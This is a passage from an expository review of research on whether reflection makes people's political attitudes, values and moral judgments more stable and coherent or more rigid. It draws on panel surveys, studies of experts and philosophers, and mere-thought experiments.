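Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. Most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 questions showed no evidence of updating.

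One question, with a φ of 0.62, was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had fixed baselines, about half would have repeated their second answer in the third interview. 147 did, about 18 more than expected, so Kiley and Vaisey estimate that about 18 people changed their minds for good.

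The number of people who changed for good is probably closer to 37, which is less than 2 percent of the sample. If 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their second answer by chance, a total of 147 people would have repeated it.

Of the 108 questions that showed some updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. On 14 of those 22, people aged 30 or under updated more than older people. On a few, including political ideology and whether other people can be trusted, evidence of updating disappeared after 30, as the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts. On others, such as government spending on health care, updating became less common but continued, which fits increasing persistence better. On the remaining eight questions, older people updated more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason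 to consider until their own parents grow old.

A follow-up by Vaisey and Kiley (2021), *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, compared how well the two models fit all three answers, not just how well they predicted the last one. They analysed each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 data sets. The settled-dispositions model was the better fit in 71 percent of these and the updating model in 16 percent. The rest were inconclusive.

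Only three questions favoured updating in every group: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars and had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. But splitting the respondents into smaller groups makes rare changes harder to detect, which helps explain why updating looks less common here than in the earlier analysis.

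A settled disposition in this sense need not be a firm conviction, because someone with no real opinion who answers at random around the middle of the scale also fits the settled model. Errors in recording or understanding the answers also push φ towards 0.5, so some updating may go unnoticed.

### How much people change over longer periods

Small changes can also add up. If a new random 1 percent of people permanently changed their minds every two years, about 18 percent would have done so at least once after 40 years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, therefore used six longer panels from Australia, Germany, Great Britain, Switzerland and the United States, covering 3 to 36 years.

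In Lersch's model, each person has a starting point, and their answers drift from it in a straight line. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 questions, the settled-dispositions model for 112, and the active-updating model for none. Lersch concludes that people continue to change in lasting ways throughout life. However, the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would move a person from the 50th percentile of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 53rd.

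Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that these findings conflict less than they seem to. Both research groups found some lasting change on most questions, and both found that it was small. With enough people and enough years, researchers will almost always detect some change, so Edelmann and colleagues measured how much there was:

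ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D))

V(C) is the share of variation in answers that comes from people steadily changing during the study, and V(D) is the share from lasting differences between people. The formula leaves out temporary fluctuations and errors. If ω is 0.1, steady change accounts for a tenth of the systematic variation. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in the same five countries, the median ω was 0.094 and the highest was 0.26. A revised version of the paper, which covers 610 questions, also reports that individual change explains little of the systematic variation.

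These figures do not show that childhood accounts for the other nine-tenths, because lasting differences include the effects of everything that happened to a person before the first interview. A man who abandoned his religion at 40 and joined a survey at 45 would appear never to have changed. The straight-line model also misses changes that last several years and then reverse, counting much of that movement as temporary fluctuation.

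Edelmann and colleagues also compared Americans with and without a college degree. ω was lower for graduates on more than 80 percent of the 183 questions from the General Social Survey. The difference was particularly large for political ideology, where ω was almost four times as high among people without a degree. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college crystallizes people's views, so later experiences influence them less.

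They caution that college may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in age, social class and other ways. A low ω among graduates could also mean that they disagree more with one another, not that they change less, because ω is a ratio. Suppose steady change contributes 5 units of variation in both groups, while lasting differences contribute 45 units among non-graduates and 95 among graduates. Then ω is 0.10 for non-graduates and 0.05 for graduates, although both groups changed by the same amount.

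### Panels that measure values

Most of those surveys asked about attitudes and habits. Values are more abstract, and many theorists have assumed that they stop changing in early adulthood. Smallenbroek and colleagues tested this assumption with two German panels. One consisted of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathizers, followed from 1999 to 2017. The other consisted of 19,566 members of the general population, surveyed from 1990 to 2016. At the start, the average age was 28 in the activist panel and 21 in the general one.

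All four of Schwartz's broad groups of values changed up to about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important, and self-enhancement became less important. Openness to change declined in the general population but followed a curve among the activists. The participants were in their forties or early fifties when the studies ended, so the studies provide little evidence about later life.

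The general survey's measure of conservation is also questionable. It combined the importance of having children with that of a happy partnership, and new parents might rate children as more important without caring any more about tradition. The activists' survey is more convincing on this point because its questions were directly about social order, politeness and respect for tradition.

In the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues found the most change among Millennials, the youngest generation. The correlation between a person's ordering of nine values in 2008 and their ordering in 2020 averaged 0.48 for Millennials and 0.64 for Baby Boomers. Rank-order stability, which measures how well people keep their position relative to others on a value, was 0.34 for Millennials and 0.47 for Baby Boomers over the same period.

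For the whole sample, the correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after 12. Few people are likely to have changed much in one year, so most of the 12-year correlation's shortfall from 1 is probably measurement noise rather than people revising their values. If 0.53 is treated as the highest correlation the questionnaire could produce, stability over the 12 years was about 0.83 (0.44 divided by 0.53).

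Noise might also make Millennials look more changeable than they were, but it would not easily explain why their average ratings changed. Millennials came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about power and stimulation. Their rating of stimulation, relative to their other values, fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. The oldest generation's average ratings hardly changed.

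Leijen and colleagues included only people who took part in every survey from 2008 to 2020, and such people may be unusual. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used the same panel but included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, most of whom had answered only some of the surveys. They used data only up to 2019 to avoid the effects of the pandemic. They found that values changed at all ages, but still fastest in early adulthood.

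Over time, younger adults placed more importance on benevolence and conformity and less on stimulation and achievement. Among older adults, benevolence and conformity became slightly less important, while universalism continued to gain importance. Schwartz puts benevolence and universalism in the same broad group, so an average for the group would have hidden their opposite trends. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports that a large new study also found that narrower values reveal more about a person's stage of life than broad ones do.

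Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that about half the variation in their data occurred within individuals. Most of this was fluctuation in people's answers from survey to survey rather than steady change, since differences in how fast people's values drifted explained only 1 to 2 percent of the total variation.

On average, self-transcendence rose in the German data while self-enhancement, its opposite in Schwartz's circle, fell. This fits the circle, but it does not mean that individuals' values became more coherent, because the averages would look the same if some people had become more caring while others had become less ambitious.

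### Other reasons why answers settle

These researchers recorded age, education or political activity, but none measured how much people thought about their values. Age, education and political activity are each associated with things other than reflection that could make answers more stable.

A settled way of life may help keep values stable as people age. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change in public behaviour, such as going to church, than in many private attitudes. They suggest that a person who starts going to church makes friends there, who make the habit easier to keep. By middle age, most people have a job, a family and a circle of friends that could support their existing values in the same way, even if they never reconsider them.

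Older people may also experience fewer events that give them reason to change their minds. Adults often update their views when such events occur. Kiley and Vaisey followed one group from 2008 to 2012. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush as president between that group's first and second interviews, and φ for confidence in the executive branch was 0.95. It was 0.57 in the group interviewed from 2010 to 2014, when Obama was president throughout. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed updating, in a period when leading Democrats came out in favour of gay marriage and some Republicans followed.

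People also choose surroundings that suit them. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite a study of English police trainees, before training and nine months later, which suggested that people are more likely to develop a value further if they already consider it important. Someone who joins the police because she values security will probably work with others who value it too, and may hear few arguments against it.

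To find out whether reflection also affected people's values, researchers would need to record how often people reconsidered them, and then compare people of the same age with similar jobs and friends.

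## Group comparisons: are ideologues and experts more consistent, and more closed?

Politicians, political forecasters and philosophers think about politics or ethics far more than most people. If reflection makes views more coherent, their views should fit together better than other people's. If it also makes views rigid, they should be worse at responding to good evidence against their beliefs.

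Whether ideologues are closed-minded can depend on how the word is defined. *A Psychology of Ideology* defines ideological thinking partly by its resistance to evidence, which makes ideologues closed-minded by definition. Converse used the word for anyone who judges parties and policies by an abstract standard, usually how liberal or conservative they are, so whether ideologues in his sense are also rigid has to be tested.

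### Congressional candidates and the public

Converse compared 1958 candidates for the US Congress with a national sample of adults from the same year. Both groups answered similar questions on issues such as school funding, housing, foreign aid and isolationism. He measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

| Average association between | Candidates | Public |
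|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic issue and a foreign one | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

On average, a candidate's view on a domestic issue predicted their view on a foreign issue slightly better than an ordinary person's view on one domestic issue predicted their view on another.

Interviews about the 1956 election had similar results. Only about 2.5 percent of Americans relied on an abstract standard to discuss the parties, and another 9 percent mentioned one but didn't rely on it much. The largest group, 42 percent, talked about what the parties would do for farmers, workers or some other group. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, yet was sure private business should run housing and electric power. Converse thought he would have answered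 differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists were supposed to want.

Converse used the idea that communists are atheists to show that people can know which beliefs go together without knowing why. He guessed that most Americans had absorbed this idea, but that no more than a quarter would try to explain the connection. People can also change their explanations to fit a new combination of beliefs. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans, but some eighty years earlier it had been allied with the urban left, and its members had argued for that alliance equally well.

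Converse attributed some of politicians' consistency to reflection. McGuire's students became more consistent after merely answering related questions, so Converse expected politicians, who think about politics constantly, to contradict themselves less than voters do. But avoiding contradictions would not determine whether a temperance campaigner belonged on the left or the right.

A correlation across a group cannot detect personal ways in which ordinary people's views may fit together. Converse replied that such views should at least be stable, and he had interviewed the same people several times over four years. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 were on the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If everyone either has a fixed opinion or guesses afresh each time, only 6 of the 20 have an opinion. Those 6 stay on the same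 side, and 7 of the other 14 do so by chance. Converse estimated from votes in Congress that 18 congressmen in 20 would stay on the same side, which by the same arithmetic means that 16 have an opinion.

This all-or-nothing model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted the others less well, probably because a few people really were changing their minds. People who had brought up a subject themselves, such as race, gave much more stable answers about it. Caring about an issue seems to be enough to keep a person's view of it stable, even without an ideology.

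### Bad questions or no opinions?

The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could make people with settled views look fickle. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) developed this argument in *The Strength of Issues* by averaging people's answers to many questions on one subject, so that errors would tend to cancel out. They found that the averages were much more stable than single answers and concluded that most people hold stable opinions.

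But averaging cancels out random answers as well as misunderstood questions, so the improvement alone can't settle the argument. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019), looked instead at whose answers were stable. They used an American panel whose members were asked in 1972 and 1976 for their own views on four economic issues and for the presidential candidates' positions. Freeder and colleagues counted someone as knowing what went with what on an issue if they placed the Democrat to the left of the Republican both times.

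| Issues on which the person placed the candidates correctly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the person's economic views in 1972 and 1976 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

These correlations already use averages of four answers. If vague questions were the main problem, averaging should have raised the correlations in the first column too, but it barely did. General political knowledge made much less difference in this panel, with correlations of 0.57 for the least informed fifth and 0.67 for the best informed. The same person was also steadier on issues where they knew the candidates' positions than on issues where they didn't, so the pattern isn't just a result of some people filling in surveys more carefully.

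Freeder and colleagues also found that knowing the parties' positions went with stable views mainly among people who agreed with their own party. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that stable views come from reflection. A Democrat who knew the party's position and rejected it might be expected to have thought about the issue, yet such people's views fluctuated wildly on most issues, except abortion, marijuana and a few others. Taking this into account, Freeder and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on a given issue.

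They think the likeliest explanation is that many voters adopt their party's views, though they accept that others choose a party because of an issue they care about. Identity may also matter apart from party. Michigan State University describes research in the United States and the Netherlands in which people's ideological identification predicted how stable their positions were, while their education and interest in politics did not. (American graduates did change less in the General Social Survey, so the evidence on education is mixed.)

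### Does changing one opinion change the others?

If politicians' views fit together because those views follow from the same principles, changing one view should affect the rest. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested this on 2,181 congressional staff, journalists and other professionals, and on two larger samples of ordinary Americans. Participants read either nothing or one of four libertarian newspaper opinion pieces, which argued, for example, that the government wastes money on railways or runs veterans' health care badly. Everyone then answered questions on the subjects of all four pieces.

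| | Professionals | Public, sample 1 | Public, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between views on different subjects | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Effect of a piece on views of its own subject (standard deviations) | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Effect on views of the other subjects | 0.01 | 0.004 | −0.02 |

The professionals' opinions were more closely connected, as Converse would have predicted, but changing one had no detectable effect on the others, immediately or a month later. The estimate for professionals is imprecise, though, and the effect on their other opinions could have been as much as a quarter of the effect on the opinion that was targeted.

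A thoughtful reader might also have good reason not to generalize from, say, wasteful railways to wasteful hospitals. And the people the articles persuaded may have been those whose opinions were already the least connected, a possibility Coppock and Green acknowledge.

Coppock and Green suspect that the professionals' coherence comes from being corrected. In a separate experiment, they recruited people who wanted a smaller government but more spending on education, or the reverse. They pointed out the mismatch to half of them, then asked everyone about five other kinds of spending. On a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five), supporters of small government who had been corrected scored 0.17 lower than those who had not in one sample, and 0.15 lower in another. Party leaders, lobbyists and journalists correct politicians this way every day. If Coppock and Green are right, politicians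 may reflect a lot, but mainly on the inconsistencies that other people point out to them.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

Political experts all think about politics for a living, so we can learn something from their differences about how people reflect, rather than how much. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 of them for about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts gave more than 80,000 probabilities for events such as changes of government, wars and economic growth, usually by dividing 100 percent among three outcomes: no change, an increase or a decrease.

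Tetlock sorted the experts with a questionnaire about how they thought. Among other things, he asked whether they saw themselves as hedgehogs, who know one big thing and use it to explain as much as possible, or foxes, who know many small things and improvise. He also asked whether politics is more like a cloud or a clock, and whether they were keen to hear other opinions after making up their minds. Most people fell between the extremes.

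Foxes made better forecasts than hedgehogs. When they said something had a 70 percent chance, it happened closer to 70 percent of the time, and they were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Whether an expert was on the left or the right mattered far less. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality, where they presumably had the most material for building a case. Even the foxes were less accurate than simple statistical formulas.

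Tetlock also checked whether experts changed their minds when they turned out to be wrong. Before an event, he asked them how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Those three numbers determine how much the outcome should change their confidence.

Suppose an expert in 1988 is 80 percent sure that the Soviet system is stable and gives the rival view 20 percent. If she is right, the Communist Party has a 10 percent chance of losing power within five years; if the rival view is right, the chance is 50 percent. Then the party falls. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in her own view should drop to

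(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44

That is a fall of 36 points. When their forecasts failed, Tetlock's foxes lowered their confidence by about 60 percent of the amount they should have, and his hedgehogs by about 20 percent. In the example, a fox would end up about 59 percent confident and a hedgehog about 73 percent.

Experts whose forecasts had been wrong offered excuses. They said that they had nearly been right, because the hardliners' coup of August 1991 could have succeeded, that they had the timing wrong, or that their mistake had been sensible, because underestimating the Soviet Union would have been more dangerous. Any of these excuses could be true in a particular case, and Tetlock made some effort to defend them. But experts whose forecasts came true seldom said they had nearly been wrong.

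This is some of the best evidence that people can think hard about a subject and remain closed to evidence about it, because the experts had said in advance what would count against their views. It doesn't show that commitment to one big idea makes people closed, because the questionnaire that identified hedgehogs included questions about openness to other opinions. Some of the link between being a hedgehog and refusing to change one's mind therefore came from the questionnaire itself.

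Tetlock had some experts imagine in detail the various ways that events such as the break-up of Canada could unfold. As the scenarios multiplied, the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100 percent, and foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. Foxes could imagine how almost anything might happen, and imagining an outcome in detail made it seem more likely to them, so more thinking kept them open-minded but made their probability judgments less coherent.

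### When two of a person's values conflict

Tetlock had earlier proposed that the complexity of people's reasoning depends on the issue as well as the person. In *A Value Pluralism Model of Ideological Reasoning* (1986), he argued that people reason most complexly when an issue sets two of their values against each other and they hold both strongly and to a similar degree. If one value matters much more to them, they can resolve the conflict by playing down the other.

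He measured this by scoring people's writing for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. In the case of Ruth and her friend Dan, "Stealing is wrong, so Ruth should tell the police" would get the lowest score because it recognizes only one consideration. An answer saying that lying protects Dan but is unfair to the shopkeeper would score in the middle. An answer near the top would also explain how the two considerations bear on each other, for example that loyalty can excuse silence about a small theft but not about one for which an innocent person may be blamed.

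Students ranked a list of values and wrote about several policies, each of which brought a different pair of values into conflict. As predicted, their reasoning about a policy was more complex when they had ranked the two conflicting values high and close together.

The model could also explain a pattern Tetlock had found when he scored interviews with 89 members of the British House of Commons. Moderate socialists reasoned most complexly, followed by moderate conservatives and then by members at the extremes of both parties. Moderate socialists may have cared a great deal about both freedom and equality, which often conflict over taxes and public ownership. If so, the model implies that their complex reasoning came from what they valued rather than from a general habit of careful thought.

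Simple reasoning isn't always worse, either. In *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America*, Tetlock, Armor and Peterson (1994) scored the complexity of reasoning in American writing about slavery from before the Civil War. Abolitionists reasoned about as simply as slavery's most committed defenders, while politicians who would tolerate slavery in some places and not others reasoned more complexly. The abolitionists gave little weight to considerations on the other side, but those considerations gave them no good reason to change, so it would be odd to call them rigid for that.

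### Are better reasoners better at fooling themselves?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked why people keep disagreeing about facts when good evidence is easy to find. One possibility is that people reason badly, in which case good reasoners should disagree less. The other is that people protect their standing in their group. An ordinary person's opinion about global warming has no effect on the climate, but they could lose friends over the wrong one. If this second explanation is right, good reasoners have the same motive as everyone else and are better at finding support for what their group believes.

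They tested 1,111 Americans on numeracy, which covers both skill with numbers and the inclination to use numbers carefully. Each person then saw the results of an invented study. Some read about patients who had or hadn't used a new skin cream, and others about cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public. The numbers were the same:

| | Rash got better, or crime fell | Rash got worse, or crime rose | Share with the good result |
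|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream, or banned handguns | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column, and they had to decide whether the cream or the ban had made things better or worse. Many people compare 223 with 75 and conclude that the cream works, which ignores the patients who didn't use it. Others compare 223 with 107, which ignores that more than twice as many patients used the cream as didn't. The right comparison is between the proportions of patients who got better, which were 75 percent with the cream and 84 percent without it, so patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse. For other participants, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer.

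Highly numerate people did much better than less numerate people on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, people's answers depended on their politics. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with about 25 points for less numerate people.

A numerate liberal who glances at the table above will see that crime fell in most cities with a ban, and may conclude without checking that bans reduce crime. A numerate conservative who dislikes that conclusion has a reason to check it and the skill to discover that it is wrong. When the headings are swapped, the liberal checks instead.

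The extra 20 points among the numerate had a margin of error of about 16, so the effect could have been quite small. Nurse and Grant (2019) reported a similar effect in *I'll See It When I Believe It*, which used the same kind of problem to study climate change in Australia. But Persson and colleagues (2021), who fixed their analysis in advance, did not find it in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, and neither did Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. So politics probably affects how people read such tables, but it is unclear whether being good with numbers makes this worse.

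Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a different objection, which would matter even if the effect were reliable. Liberals and conservatives differ in their existing beliefs about guns as well as in their group loyalties. You would check a $900 receipt for a bag of groceries, but probably not a $45 one, because you know roughly what groceries cost. Someone who has long believed that gun bans reduce crime may likewise check a surprising table because it conflicts with that belief, not out of loyalty to a group, and a person who is good with numbers will get more out of checking.

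*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) measured people's factual beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of political identity from that of existing beliefs. Political identity still had an effect of its own, but it was no larger among more sophisticated thinkers. The effect of existing beliefs grew fairly consistently with sophistication.

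*Bayesian or Biased?* (2020) measured how far people's beliefs moved in response to evidence. Participants estimated how likely a political claim was to be true, received a hint that was informative but not always right, and then gave a new estimate. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, ended up closer to the estimates given by Bayes' rule. There was little sign that they were more biased than low scorers towards their own side.

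On this evidence, careful thinkers are not reasoning to protect anyone's approval, but they may still be somewhat rigid. People who check only the results that surprise them will catch errors in evidence against their beliefs and miss errors in evidence for them. This can preserve a false belief, although clear evidence, like that in *Bayesian or Biased?*, can evidently still shift their views.

### Philosophers

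Philosophers are trained to spot inconsistencies and to follow arguments they dislike, so studying them can test whether practice at reflection helps. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave them pairs of well-known cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, you can save them by turning the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, you can save them by pushing a man in front of it. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly.

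The order in which moral cases are presented shouldn't affect people's judgments about them, but it affected philosophers about as much as other people. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion about it. Making people wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't help either. The same was true of a choice between two responses to a deadly disease, where people take more risks if the description mentions deaths instead of lives saved.

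An earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found something more worrying. After judging the cases, philosophers said whether they accepted general principles, such as the doctrine that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. The order of the cases affected those answers too. Some philosophers had apparently fitted a principle to judgments that depended on which story came first. Their views would have looked coherent, and they could no doubt have defended them, but the coherence rested on an accident. (These are brief answers to puzzles, and a philosopher writing a book about the doctrine would have many chances to notice the problem.)

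Coherence also includes whether people's actions match their values. In a survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), 60 percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45 percent of professors outside philosophy. Reflection may have changed many of the ethicists' opinions about eating meat, but it seems to have had much less effect on what they ate.

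David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. Philosophers' views as a group had changed only a little by then.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks | 56% | 62% |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59% | 59% |
| One should turn the trolley to save five people | 68% | 63% |

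Bourget and Chalmers invited a much wider range of philosophers in 2020, so some of these differences reflect who answered. They also compared the answers of people who took part both times, and the net shifts were mostly modest. But larger changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the invented panel whose average never moved. A steady majority doesn't show that philosophers are closed-minded, since there may have been no good new argument about free will in those eleven years.

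Philosophers' opinions on different questions are correlated. In the 2009 survey, those who believed in God were also more likely to think that the mind is more than physical and that free will exists but is incompatible with determinism. Arguments connect these views, but students may also adopt the whole set from their teachers, much as Converse's voters adopted theirs from a party.

The same survey shows that it can be misleading to credit reflection for what reflective people believe. About 72 percent of philosophers of religion believed in God, against 15 percent of philosophers overall. The arguments may have convinced the specialists, who have thought about them longest, but believers are also more likely to want a career in the subject, to have had a personal stake in the answer before they began, and to have colleagues who share their belief. Politicians and forecasters differ from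 the public in similar ways. Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues, and it is hard to say whether fame made them overconfident or journalists prefer people who sound sure.

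## Experiments on thinking alone

Experimenters can randomly assign people to spend a minute and a half thinking, though not to become philosophers. The psychologist Abraham Tesser and his collaborators ran such experiments in the 1970s, giving people no new information and nobody to argue with. Participants' attitudes tended to polarize, meaning that they became more extreme in the direction they already leaned. The network theory of attitudes also predicts this result, known as the mere-thought effect.

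Most of these experiments measured how far attitudes moved, and only a few also tested whether people had become harder to persuade. Ruth might go from liking Dan to adoring him and still be willing to change her mind about him for a good reason.

### Ninety seconds of thought

In 1973 Sadler and Tesser reported that people who had time to think about a likeable or dislikeable partner in an experiment felt more strongly about him afterwards than people who had something else to do. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) gave 64 psychology students descriptions of 30 fictitious people. Each description consisted of four adjectives for half the students and eight for the rest. The students rated how much they liked each person on a scale from −7 to 7.

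The researchers then picked two people each student had moderately liked (rated 3 or 4) and two the student had moderately disliked. Half the students spent 90 seconds thinking about each of the four, considering what sort of person he was, how they felt about him and what others would think of him. The other half filled in an unrelated questionnaire. Then everyone rated each person again.

After thought, 67 of 128 attitudes (52 percent) had become more extreme, compared with 50 of 128 (39 percent) after distraction. Nearly all of the difference came from the shorter descriptions, as the average changes in rating show.

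| | Four adjectives | Eight adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Thought about the person | 0.53 points away from neutral | 0.13 points towards neutral |
| Did something else | 0.34 points towards neutral | 0.13 points towards neutral |

The researchers chose ratings that were some way from neutral, and a few of those would have been there by chance, so some drift back towards neutral was likely in every group. The comparison between thinkers and distracted students is still fair. Even among the thinkers, almost half the attitudes did not become more extreme.

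### Why attitudes become more extreme

According to Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), Tesser's explanation is that thinking makes people's beliefs about a thing more consistent with their overall evaluation of it. On this account, attitudes become more extreme as a by-product of this growing coherence. Brace (2008), in *Individual Differences in Perception of People*, describes three ways beliefs can become more consistent. Suppose a card describes a man as cheerful, loyal, quiet and untidy, and you like the sound of him. You may add beliefs that the card doesn't mention, such as that he is generous. You may reinterpret "quiet" as thoughtful, where someone who disliked him would have read it as sullen. Or you may decide that untidiness doesn't matter.

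Tesser and Cowan tested the reinterpretation idea in 1977 by giving people two positive or two negative adjectives together with a neutral one. People who had time to think polarized more than distracted people, and they tended to read the neutral adjective as matching the other two.

If people add beliefs as they think, that would explain why the number of adjectives mattered in the 1975 experiment. Four adjectives leave more gaps to fill than eight, and a new belief has fewer existing ones to agree with. However, when the students listed their thoughts about each person, the thinkers did not list more thoughts that fitted their attitude than the distracted students did. Tesser and Cowan attribute this to the measure, because students had unlimited time to write and the distracted ones could think of more as they wrote. Sadler and Tesser had found the expected difference, with thinkers listing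 more thoughts that fitted their attitude and about as many that didn't. So thinking seems to add supporting thoughts without removing doubts, at least over a minute or two.

*Lionizing those who Agree and Demonizing those who Disagree* reports a related experiment on how people see each side of the abortion debate. Participants who wrote down personality traits for people on each side came to think better of those who agreed with them, and worse of those who didn't, than participants who only wrote synonyms for traits. The more extreme the traits people came up with, the more extreme their attitudes were afterwards.

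Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, add that people's confidence in their thoughts matters as well as the thoughts themselves. With some time to think, people become surer of their thoughts, and this confidence makes their attitudes more extreme. With too much time, they struggle to think of anything more, which undermines their confidence and reverses the effect. Ruth could easily name four good things about Dan, but if she had to name fifteen, she might begin to doubt her high opinion of him.

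Tesser and Conlee had reported earlier, in 1975, that the probability of an attitude becoming more extreme rose steadily with the time spent thinking. The two findings are compatible if their participants stopped before they ran out of thoughts.

Downing and colleagues suspected that some of the effect comes from repetition rather than from people reworking their underlying beliefs. People who think about something may silently repeat their verdict on it, and the repetition could itself make the verdict more extreme.

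Thinking longer doesn't always make attitudes more polarized. Brace expected it to when people thought about individuals or groups described as rebel insurgents, but it didn't. Participants had first rated the same descriptions without being told about insurgents, so the new label itself may have changed their ratings. Tesser and Cowan's overall difference was barely statistically significant, although the difference for short descriptions was much clearer. Most of this work also predates preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data. Nobody seems to have published a preregistered replication of the original effect.

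### Asking people how sure they are

In *Rating our certainty*, Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether rating your confidence in an opinion encourages doubt. They ran three online experiments, each with 200 adults from Britain and the United States. In one, participants rated how much they liked 30 paintings, from −10 to 10. In another, they rated their agreement with 20 general statements, such as that a person's appearance and birthday can reveal their fate. In the last, they guessed when paintings were made, on a scale from 1500 to 2000. About half the participants in each experiment, chosen at random, also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every answer.

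Double and colleagues measured extremity by squaring each answer, so −8 and 8 both count as 64. They put the dates on the same scale, with 1750 as zero.

| What people judged | Average squared answer with confidence ratings | Without | Effect of the ratings (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much they liked a painting | 26.5 | 22.0 | 0.28 more extreme |
| Whether they agreed with a statement | 41.9 | 37.0 | 0.29 more extreme |
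| When a painting was made | 22.2 | 25.4 | 0.29 less extreme |

These effects are small. For the liking of paintings, the typical distance from neutral, calculated by taking square roots, is about 5.1 points with confidence ratings and 4.7 without.

The effects are also uncertain. All three p values were between 0.039 and 0.046, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Double and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect an effect of 0.40. If the true effects are as small as the ones they found, each experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting its effect, and the chance of all three doing so was about one in eight.

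Nobody rated the same painting twice, so the experiments don't show anyone's opinion of a painting becoming more extreme. The confidence question came after each answer, so it could affect only later answers. Participants who knew the question was coming may have preferred answers they could feel confident in. In all three experiments, people were surer of extreme answers than of middling ones. This doesn't by itself explain why rating confidence made some answers more extreme, because it was just as true of the dates, where rating confidence made answers more moderate.

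Double and colleagues think the difference depends on whether a question has a correct answer. Asking "how confident are you?" about a date may remind people that they are guessing, while asking it about a painting they like may encourage them to stand by their first reaction. This is plausible, but the date questions were also harder. Average confidence was 49 out of 100 for dates, compared with 90 for liking and 81 for agreement. Within each experiment, the effect did not detectably depend on how confident people were about a particular item, though Double and colleagues still suspect that confidence plays a part. Testing easy factual questions would help separate the two explanations. The more cautious guesses about dates were not significantly more accurate.

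A 2018 experiment by Double and Damian Birney comes closer to measuring rigidity. People who rated their confidence while working on a mental task later judged their performance more in line with their earlier predictions, and less in line with the new evidence of how well they had actually done.

### Wanting a different attitude

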